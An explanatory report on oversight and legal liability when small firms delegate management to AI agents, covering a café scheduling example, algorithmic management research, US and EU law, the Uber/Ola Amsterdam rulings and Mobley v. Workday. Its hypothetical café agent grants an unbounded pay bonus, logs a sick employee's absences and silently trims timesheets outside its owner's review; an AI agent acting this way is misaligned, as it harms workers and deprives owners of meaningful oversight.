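# Oversight and accountability when small organizations delegate management to AI agents

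## What changes when a small organization lets software manage

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a payment card or a scheduling system. Small organizations have begun to give these agents parts of a manager's job, including recruiting, scheduling shifts, assessing and disciplining staff, answering customers and ordering stock. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent hired staff and later recommended dismissing an employee.

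After handing over this work, the owner (the person or people who control the organization and on whose behalf the AI agent acts) still has to stay in charge of decisions that nobody on the premises is making. There is also the legal question of who must compensate a worker who loses wages, or a customer who loses money, because of an agent's mistake. It could be the vendor, the company that supplies the AI agent or decision software. It could also be the formal employer, the legal entity that is party to the employment contract and owes the employer's duties, regardless of who gives the daily orders. In a small firm the formal employer is usually the owner's own company, though it can be a staffing agency.

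### One vacant shift, filled twice

Suppose a café has twelve employees, and on Friday evening the one who is due to open at seven on Saturday writes that she is ill.

With older scheduling software, the owner marks a shift as vacant. The program scores each employee in a table, adding points for being free and for knowing how to use the coffee machine, and subtracting points for hours already worked that week. It then lists the employees by score. Somebody set the point values in advance, and the same table always gives the same order. The owner reads the list, perhaps skips the top person because he worked late on Thursday, and calls someone to fill the shift.

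An AI agent works in a loop. The language model receives the owner's standing instructions, the sick employee's message and a description of the available tools, all as text. It then produces text that includes a command, such as a request to open the rota. An ordinary program carries out the command and returns the result to the model as more text. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

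On this Friday the agent opens the rota and finds three people free. It texts one, who can work only until eleven, so it splits the shift and offers the rest to a colleague, who wants extra pay. The agent agrees to five dollars an hour more because its instructions include keeping the café open and set no limit on bonuses. It corrects the rota, informs the payroll service, and records in its notes that the sick employee has now missed three Saturdays.

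The owner made none of these choices. A human shift manager would have made them too, but the owner would know that manager and could ask about them on Monday. The note about absences may be the most dangerous step, although it looks routine. California, like many other states, forbids employers to punish workers for taking protected sick leave, and if the tally later leads to someone getting fewer hours, that can count as punishment.

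Older software could also act without a human. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023), the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that a tutoring company's software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company settled for $365,000, as Diez recounts in *From Hire to Fire*, so no court ruled on the claim. The software followed a rule that anyone with access to its settings could have read. By contrast, nobody wrote a rule that a Saturday morning is worth an extra five dollars an hour, and an AI agent given the same facts again might have produced a different figure. The log of what an agent did therefore matters more than its settings.

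Statutes tend to cover both kinds of program under the term automated decision system, meaning software whose scores, recommendations or decisions assist or replace human judgment. They often pair it with human review, a person's examination of a machine's output before or after it takes effect. The owner could read the agent's log on Sunday, or could install an approval gate, a point where the AI agent must wait for a person's consent, for any offer above the normal wage. Either step is meaningful review only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. An owner who taps "approve" on a phone at ten at night has the authority but may lack the other three.

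### Six functions of a manager

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a human manager's job, such as assigning, monitoring and rating work and disciplining workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, quotes a shorter definition, "the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms". The most widely used account of those functions is in *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), which reviews research from sociology, law, computing and management. It uses an older division of managerial control into direction, evaluation and discipline, and finds that employers use algorithms for each in two ways.

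Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending. Restricting means limiting what workers can see and do; food-delivery platforms, for instance, showed riders only some of the open shifts. Recommending means making suggestions that steer workers towards the choice the designer prefers. Recommending can do good. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counselors, used machine learning to find that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid. The charity's system moved such messages up the queue, and the wait for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

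Evaluation consists of recording and rating. Recording is the close monitoring of work, often in real time. The delivery company UPS measured its drivers' work in minutes because it calculated that saving one minute per driver per day was worth almost $15 million. Rating combines these records with the opinions of customers and colleagues to produce a score or a forecast of future performance. One company in the review gave each contractor a single "kharma" number, and those with higher numbers got better access to new projects.

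Discipline includes replacing and rewarding workers. Replacing means quickly or automatically removing workers who fall short and recruiting substitutes. Platforms remove workers by deactivating their accounts, which ends their access to work. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, closed the accounts of people who regularly submitted proposals and won no projects. Rewarding means immediately giving compliant or high-performing workers more work, better pay or just points in a game.

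Most of the six functions appear in the café within a few minutes. The agent never texted one colleague, which is restricting, because that person didn't learn a shift was open. The five dollars were a reward, and the note about Saturdays was a record. If that note later moves the sick employee down the list for good shifts, it has become a rating, and if the agent advertises for a new Saturday opener, it has begun to replace her. A platform needs a team of engineers to build each of these functions, but the café's owner may have started them all with one sentence about keeping the place staffed.

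It is less certain how far the findings apply to a café, because Kellogg and colleagues drew mainly on platforms and large companies and wrote before AI agents built on language models were in use. They also found that results varied with how employers organized the work. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a market for very small online tasks, workers competed for jobs and had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory, which offered similar work, organized it more like an assembly line and left people freer to choose their hours. One study in the review, especially relevant to small employers, found that employers who settled disputes through personal relationships could show less regard for due process than those who used algorithmic systems. An owner who knows everybody may have favorites, and a worker who is not among them might do better under a consistent rule if someone can see and correct it.

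### Who answers in law

Software has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, be a party to a contract, owe a duty or pay damages. An organization therefore keeps its duties whatever an AI agent does for it. Diez, writing for a law-review blog, notes that many proposed rules on AI at work only clarify that existing employment law applies when an employer delegates a decision to software.

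How the law reaches that result is less obvious. When a human shift manager does wrong, the injured person normally relies on vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer or principal liable for wrongs committed by those who act for it. That person shows that the manager committed a wrong within the scope of the job. As a rule, the employer cannot then escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the manager with care.

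It is tempting to count an AI agent among "those who act for" the owner, and the shared word "agent" does not help. A legal agent is a person or firm that acts on another's behalf and under its control, and both sides have to consent to the arrangement. A program can do neither. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view nobody is, strictly speaking, vicariously liable for an AI agent. The café acts through it, much as it acts through its cash register, and answers for the act as its own. (A vendor is a firm and can be a legal agent, which is the point in dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*.)

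The organization usually pays under either route. The outcomes may differ when a wrong depends on carelessness or intent. An employer is liable for a human manager's carelessness, but software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the claimant may have to show that the owner was at fault in picking the tool, writing its instructions or never looking at what it did. Intentional discrimination raises the same difficulty. A claim of disparate impact avoids it, because the claimant has to show that a rule has an unequal effect on a protected group, not that anyone intended it. Courts could also remove the difference by judging an AI agent's conduct as they judge an employee's. There is little case law either way.

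### When the owner pays personally

Most owners trade through a company and are not ordinarily liable for its debts. Sole traders and partners in an ordinary partnership are personally liable for the debts of the business. The exception that should concern company owners is wages, which they may have to pay themselves if the company doesn't.

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, defines "employer" to include any person who acts in the employer's interest in relation to an employee. To decide whether an individual meets this definition, courts consider whether that person had the power to hire and fire, controlled schedules and conditions, set the rate and method of pay, and kept the records. In *Irizarry v. Catsimatidis* (2013), a federal appeals court held the owner and chief executive of a New York supermarket chain personally liable to its workers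 because he controlled the company's operations, although nothing showed that he had caused the underpayment himself.

This would apply to an AI agent that approves timesheets and trims the minutes people work after closing to stay within the wage budget. The owner may never have opened a timesheet, but still has the power to hire, fire and set pay, which software cannot hold, and can switch the agent off at any time. The workers can claim the missing wages, and normally an equal sum in addition unless the employer proves that it acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

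California's Labor Code likewise lets workers pursue an owner, director, officer or managing agent who "causes" certain wage violations. Appeal courts there have required some personal involvement, so an owner who stayed out of the matter may escape liability. Whether writing the AI agent's instructions counts as involvement is untested, but it seems more likely than not. Under federal tax law, an owner who willfully fails to pass on the taxes withheld from staff wages can also owe the full amount personally.

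Individuals face less liability under discrimination law. Under the federal statutes, courts generally hold the organization liable rather than the supervisor or owner personally. California does the same for discrimination but holds individuals personally liable for harassment they commit.

### One person as owner, reviewer and appeal body

A large employer that buys an AI agent has staff who can oversee it. The personnel department knows that sick leave must not count against anyone, a lawyer reads the vendor's contract, and a worker who objects to a decision can take it to someone who did not make it. In a firm of twelve people, the owner chooses the agent, pays for it, reviews its work and hears the complaints about it. To uphold a complaint, the owner has to conclude that they chose the wrong agent or instructed it badly.

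Small organizations are also short of time. Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* (2026), a report from a payroll company, describes the owner's hours and attention as the most important resource in a business with only a handful of employees. AI agents appeal to owners mainly because they save time, but human review uses up the hours they were meant to save. The usual answer is to review only unusual cases. Axios' column *Running your AI-first business* has the agent draft emails, issue invoices and book meetings, and advises the owner to design the workflow once and "then only touch the exceptions". But it is largely the agent that decides which cases are exceptions, and it would not count the trimmed timesheets among them.

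Small firms also buy their tools ready-made. Kellogg and colleagues trace the opacity of workplace algorithms to trade secrecy, the technical knowledge needed to understand them, and the nature of machine learning. In the companies they reviewed, opacity mostly gave the employer an advantage over the worker. A café owner, however, knows almost as little about how the tool works as the staff do, and only the vendor can examine it. Vendors can fairly reply that they sell one product to thousands of firms, cannot know what each firm tells its agent to do, and could not charge a small subscription if they had to insure every customer against employment disputes. Their standard terms therefore commonly limit their liability. An owner with little money for lawyers will probably sign these terms without reading them and learn about the limit only after a claim arrives.

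One advantage of being small is that dismissals are rare enough for the owner to look into each one properly. A firm of twelve dismisses someone perhaps once a year. Decisions about hours and pay come up every day, which is too often for the owner to review each one as carefully.

### The headcounts at which the law begins

Several of the main employment laws in the United States apply only above a certain number of employees.

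| Law | Subject | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | 15 |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability, including reasonable accommodation | 15 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Age, for people of 40 and over | 20 |
| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | All of these grounds and others | 5 (harassment: 1) |
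| Section 1981, from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Intentional race discrimination in contracts | No minimum |
| Fair Labor Standards Act | Minimum wage and overtime | No minimum; depends on sales or interstate commerce |

The three federal laws that set a minimum number of employees apply only if the employer has that many in at least twenty weeks of the current or previous year. Part-time staff on the payroll count toward the minimum, but an AI agent does not, no matter how much of a manager's work it does.

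The twelve-person café is therefore outside all three. In California, the state's broad law covers it. Protection elsewhere varies by state. New York's human rights law covers employers of any size, while Mississippi has no general statute against discrimination by private employers. In a twelve-person Mississippi firm, an age rule like the one alleged in *iTutorGroup* would not violate federal age discrimination law. Section 1981 would still cover a refusal to hire someone because of race, but it requires proof of intent, and there would be very little evidence of intent if an AI agent screened out most Black applicants without anyone wanting that result.

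Legislators set these numbers to spare small businesses the cost of compliance, when headcount was a reasonable measure of a business's size. Headcount may now be a less reliable measure. *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes TurboAI, a study-tools company with 8.5 million users, revenue of about $1 million a month and 13 employees. One of its founders said it would have needed more than 100 employees two and a half years earlier. This is the founder's own estimate and mostly concerns engineers. Still, a company with 13 employees is exempt from the three federal laws in the table that set a minimum, while 100 employees would put it well above every minimum listed.

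### How many small firms use AI

The main surveys count firms that use AI for any purpose, even drafting an email. None separately counts firms that let an AI agent manage people, so the figures are at best an upper limit on how common that practice is.

The largest survey is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses did so from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was below 20% among firms with four or fewer employees, and it did not change significantly over those months among firms with fewer than 20. The overall rate has since risen to 24.6% in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page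 by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the Census series. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted the October release by firm size and found averages of 40.7% at firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% at those with 20 to 49. The overall rate mostly describes small firms, because it counts each firm once and the great majority of American employers have fewer than 20 staff. A reasonable guess for small firms is therefore somewhat over a fifth.

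The survey has weaknesses of its own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that some 117,000 businesses answered in the months when the Bureau asked additional questions about AI, a response rate of around 10%. If businesses that use AI are more or less willing than others to respond, the results will be biased despite the large sample. The survey also omits farms and businesses without employees. In November 2025, the Bureau widened its question from AI "in producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, so results since then cannot be compared with those from earlier years.

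Other counts are far higher. More than half of all businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data appear to come from Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and expense software, and its customers are probably not typical small businesses. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, summarized in the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, found that 78% of American firms were using AI around the turn of 2026. The British part of the survey excluded businesses with fewer than ten employees. The Census figure is the safer guide for a firm of twelve people.

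Gusto studied whether small firms that adopt AI go on to hire. It compared the payrolls of 1,593 customers that used generative AI with those of 669 that knew of it but had not adopted it. After a year, the adopters' headcount was about 7% higher relative to the others, and about 10% higher among firms with fewer than ten employees. Firms with 10 to 24 employees, the café's bracket, showed no measurable change. Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* first reported the overall figure as 5% in September 2026, then corrected it using new information from Gusto. The sample was not random, because the firms were Gusto customers who had chosen to answer a survey, and owners already planning to expand may have been quicker to try AI. An earlier report on the same survey, Gusto's *Main Street Meets Machine Learning*, found that small businesses used generative AI mostly to find,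 summarize and communicate information, and much less for higher-stakes tasks.

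## Drivers dismissed by software on Uber and Ola

Ride-hailing and food-delivery companies gave software much of a manager's work years before a small firm could buy an AI agent, and drivers and couriers have been challenging the results ever since. These disputes involved automated decision systems that scored people and acted on the scores, not AI agents. But Uber defended itself by saying that a person had looked at the decision first, and a small employer may one day want to say the same. In 2023 an Amsterdam court examined whether Uber's claim was true.

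### How the apps assign, price, rate and deactivate

Uber's software collects passengers' requests for a few seconds, then pairs the whole group with the free drivers in the area to reduce overall waiting. Uber calls this batched matching. A driver can lose a trip to someone farther away and never find out. A second system, upfront pricing, sets the fare before the trip begins, based on the expected time and distance and current demand. After the trip, the passenger rates the driver from one to five stars, and a driver whose average falls too low risks losing their account.

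Other programs look for fraud. At Uber, they flagged drivers who seemed to have taken detours to inflate the fare or accepted trips they did not mean to complete, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Ola, an Indian competitor that also operated in Britain, gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", both of which appear in WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case against it. (WageIndicator is a foundation that collects information on wages and labor law.)

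Delivery companies have often used scores to decide who gets to work. Couriers book time slots in advance, and those with higher scores choose first. A courier with a low score keeps the account, but others have already booked the Friday evening slots.

### What researchers found among drivers

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers for *Working with Machines* (2015), and also read drivers' forums and company blogs. Drivers had about fifteen seconds to accept a request and were not told why it had come to them. Some switched the app off to avoid unwanted requests, since refusing too many could count against them. Many ignored surge pricing, temporary fare increases meant to attract drivers to busy areas, because the increase might end before they arrived.

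A year later, Rosenblat and Stark's *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016) drew on interviews with seven Uber drivers and nine months of reading drivers' forums. Drivers had to accept trips without seeing the destination or the likely fare. Rosenblat and Stark argued that the star ratings gave passengers a role like a middle manager's. Both studies describe well how the work felt and what drivers did about it, but their samples are too small to show how common any of it was, and Uber has changed the app several times since.

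Later researchers had much better data, partly because drivers had begun to use their legal right to copies of it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns et al., 2025) analyzed about 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had requested their own records. After Uber introduced more variable pricing in 2023, average hourly pay, before costs and adjusted for inflation, fell from about £22 to £19, while Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Uber did not accept the figures. The drivers were volunteers and may not have been typical, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from that of other changes, such as the number of drivers on the road.

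The evidence on deactivation is thinner. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Human Rights Watch campaigns on the issue, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even half that rate of wrongful deactivation would be high for a decision that stops someone's income. Simet and Bacciarelli also cite the organization's research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings.

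### Article 22 and the right to an explanation

Drivers who are not employees usually cannot claim unfair dismissal, so in Europe they turned to data protection law, which protects people whatever their contract says. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators treat this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person has not objected.

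Under the prohibition, a company may still score and deactivate drivers, as *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) points out. But it may not let software alone make a decision with serious consequences unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Consent rarely helps an employer, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse it.

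Most disputes are over the meaning of "solely". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Amsterdam judgments, summarizes the European regulators' guidelines. Under these guidelines, symbolic human involvement does not count. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should also consider all the relevant data, which takes time.

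The rule can also cover vendors. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells fraud or performance scores might be making the decision if its customers nearly always follow those scores.

The right to an explanation comes mainly from Article 15, which lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Scholars long disagreed about what this means. In an influential 2017 reading, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that a company only has to describe how its system works in general, not why it made a particular decision about one person. The practical objection is that Article 22 guarantees people the chance to contest a decision, which they cannot do without knowing the grounds for it.

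### What the Amsterdam court asked Uber to show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on April 4, 2023. One concerned four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. In the others, six British drivers sought data from Uber and three sought data from Ola, according to a report collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The British App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps workers obtain their data, supported the claims. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands, according to the union.

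The four deactivated drivers each received a notice that Uber had found fraud in breach of its terms. Nobody from Uber had spoken to them or asked for their side, and they lost a good deal of income.

Uber answered that its software only flagged drivers. A specialist risk team then investigated and deactivated a driver only if two of its employees agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the first trial. The lower court accepted that humans made the decisions. As described, this process looks stricter than what most small employers do before dismissing someone.

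The appeal judges wanted evidence that the procedure had worked as Uber described. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the deactivation case, Uber said that members of the team, based in Kraków, had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. But the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after the first warning and temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. It concluded that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that this ruling overturned the lower court on this point and made the decisions "solely automated" in law.

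Uber lost because it could not show that the involvement of its employees in Kraków had made a difference. The court did not find that they had left the files unopened, and they may have examined them carefully. It also did not rule on whether the four drivers had committed fraud.

In the other two cases, the drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, calculated fares and estimated the likelihood of fraud. The court granted most of these requests but refused one driver's. It required the companies to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that secrecy could justify withholding only some details. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding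 that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the material to the court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Metikoš welcomes this part of the judgments but criticizes the court for limiting the right to an explanation to decisions that fall under Article 22. The Austrian data protection authority had gone further in 2020 and ordered an explanation of a process that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a competent reviewer rightly escapes the prohibition, but it may also escape the duty to explain the software the reviewer relied on. A worker could then be denied an explanation of a score that their manager follows nine times out of ten.

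Uber had to give the deactivated drivers access to the personal data behind the decisions, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and had been used lawfully. The order did not restore their accounts or compensate them for lost work. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained the dismissals of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. In a separate case in 2021, a court had ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers by default because Uber had not appeared. Uber told the press that it had not known of the case, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

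### An €825 million fine and two Italian ones

Regulators can impose penalties that individual drivers cannot obtain. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

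*Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes the finding in this case as a "complete absence of human intervention", whereas the Amsterdam dispute had been about whether employees did enough. By Rijo's calculation, the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide revenue in 2025, against a maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled.

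In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million over similar practices. Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence score", based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and let couriers with higher scores book slots first. The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to its roughly 19,000 couriers, had not ensured that the scores were accurate and fair, and had no procedure for couriers to reach a person and contest a result.

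The second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old courier killed in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. After his death, an automatic message arrived saying that his account was closed for breach of the terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The scoring and the assignment of orders still lacked adequate human intervention. The app had also tracked couriers' location when they were not working and passed the data to other companies. Foodinho had used facial recognition to check identities without a valid legal basis. The Garante banned further use of the facial data and ordered the company to rewrite its deactivation messages.

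Accuracy statistics would miss an error like the message to Galassi. His account may have met some condition for closure, but anyone who knew why he had stopped responding would not have sent the message.

### The companies' case for automation

Platforms have serious reasons to automate. They handle far more trips than dispatchers could assign by hand, and matching within seconds is much of what passengers and drivers pay them for. A driver who is dangerous or defrauding passengers can do further harm before a person reviews the case. Publishing exactly what triggers a fraud alert would also make fraud easier.

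Many drivers value choosing their own hours, which automatic matching makes possible. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) used Uber's data to estimate that drivers gained more than twice as much from this arrangement as they would from less flexible ones. One of the researchers worked for Uber, and the estimate depends on a model of the pay drivers would accept to work at a given hour.

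Sterling reports that Uber made narrower arguments against the 2026 fine. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The regulator disputes the second claim. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number is a reason for a smaller fine, but it excludes temporary blocks and other years.

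These reasons support automatic matching and, in urgent cases, an automatic temporary block. They give much weaker support for making a block permanent without hearing the driver, because by then the danger has passed and there is time to ask. Uber now says its policies include human review and a way to contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). If so, a platform of that size can evidently operate with human review.

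### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's main response was the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. A directive requires governments to change their national laws, and the deadline for this one was December 2, 2026.

Its first part concerns who is an employee. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume an employment relationship, and the platform has to prove otherwise. These facts include the use of automated monitoring and decision systems. The presumption applies in tax, criminal or social security proceedings only if a country chooses to apply it there. For contracts that predate the deadline, it covers only the period from the deadline onward.

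Much depends on whether platform workers are classed as employees. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, where most platforms treat couriers as self-employed. After expenses, the workers earned less than €4 an hour, about a third of the minimum wage. Courts have not always ruled that platform workers are employees. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions.

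Platforms can also place another company between themselves and the worker. In German food delivery, subcontractors employ many of the riders whose work is directed by a platform's app. The directive requires governments to give such workers the same protection, where appropriate by making both companies liable. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) favors a stricter rule proposed by the Bundesrat, the chamber representing Germany's states, which would require platforms to employ their riders directly.

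The second part of the directive regulates algorithmic management and also protects the self-employed. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or on private conversations. They may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work, which the Garante had found Foodinho doing. They also may not predict whether someone will join a union or strike, or infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, disability or state of health. These bans apply from the start of recruitment.

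Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to overrule them. Unlike Article 22, the directive protects these staff from dismissal and other retaliation for overruling the systems. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how individual decisions affect workers. These safeguards depend on capable reviewers noticing mistakes, and experiments have tested whether they do.

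The directive also fills the gap that Metikoš criticized. Workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or *supported*, so adding a reviewer no longer removes the duty to explain. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker can then request a review and must receive a written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. A worker who complains on the tenth day may therefore not get a reply until after the correction deadline. Most self-employed workers have these rights too, but the directive excludes those who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation.

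Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had rules on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had some of the required provisions. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

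Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, a driver there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court. Article 22 already applies because it is part of an EU regulation, which needs no national law to take effect.

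### From a platform to a firm of twelve

The GDPR has no minimum headcount, so a café in Lisbon with twelve employees must comply with Article 22, as Uber must. The regulation does not cover a café in Ohio that serves and employs people only in that state. Britain, where most of the Amsterdam claimants drove, kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed the rule on automated decisions in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the United States, any general duty to have a person review such decisions depends on state law, such as California's law against dismissal by software alone.

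The Platform Work Directive covers businesses of any size that provide a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, at a customer's request, if organizing individuals' paid work is an essential part of the service and the business uses automated monitoring or decision systems. It will not cover most cafés, because a café whose customers walk in and order at the counter does not meet these conditions. A cleaning company with twelve cleaners, online bookings and an AI agent that allocates the jobs seems to meet them all, although courts may decide that legislators did not have ordinary cleaning companies in mind. The directive gives small platforms little relief, though governments may let them update certain information for the authorities once a year instead of every six months.

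Parts of the directive would make little difference in a small firm even if they applied. The café's staff already have employment contracts, so they would gain nothing from a presumption of employment. Protecting the reviewer from dismissal is pointless when the reviewer owns the business. Employees in Europe, unlike the self-employed drivers, can usually challenge a dismissal under ordinary employment law.

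The Amsterdam court's demand for proof is more useful to a small employer, even one outside the GDPR. Suppose the café's AI agent recommends dismissing the Saturday opener and the owner approves. An owner who dismisses one person a year cannot produce statistics on how often they overrule the agent, but they can talk to the employee before deciding, check the rota and messages themselves, and write down their reasons. The conversation takes perhaps half an hour in a café, and Uber could not show that it had held one with its drivers.

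Shift allocation is harder to judge than dismissal, because a single rota doesn't look like a decision about someone's livelihood. Losing one Saturday probably doesn't affect a worker significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but several months of reduced hours might. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The café's agent would do much the same if it used its note about the missed Saturdays to fill the next rota. An owner who reviews only dismissals would not notice.

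## Automated hiring and the case of Mobley v. Workday

Applicants rejected by software usually know less about the decision than the drivers who sued Uber. The rejection email doesn't show whether a person read the application or what score a program gave it. In the United States, the leading case on who is legally responsible for such a rejection is *Mobley v. Workday*, which a job applicant filed in a federal court in California in February 2023. He sued Workday, the software vendor, but none of the employers. The tools in dispute are automated decision systems, not AI agents, and many of the employers are large. But small firms buy screening software too, and they need to know whether a vendor's liability would replace their own or add to it.

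### More than a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Judge Rita Lin set out his allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He alleges that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that all rejected him. One job, at Hewlett Packard, required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

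Mobley's résumé listed Morehouse and the year he graduated, 1995, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he argues that people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse on these.

Workday sells personnel software by subscription and runs the application pages on its customers' websites. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Two others, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that the tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers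 keep full control of hiring.

### The ruling that Workday could be a legal agent

Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any of his theories, but she allowed him to amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Her order of July 12, 2024 addressed the amended complaint. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If a claim survives, the plaintiff still has to prove it.

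Mobley had argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Lin rejected this argument because employment agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself before he reached Workday's software. She did not allow him to amend the claim.

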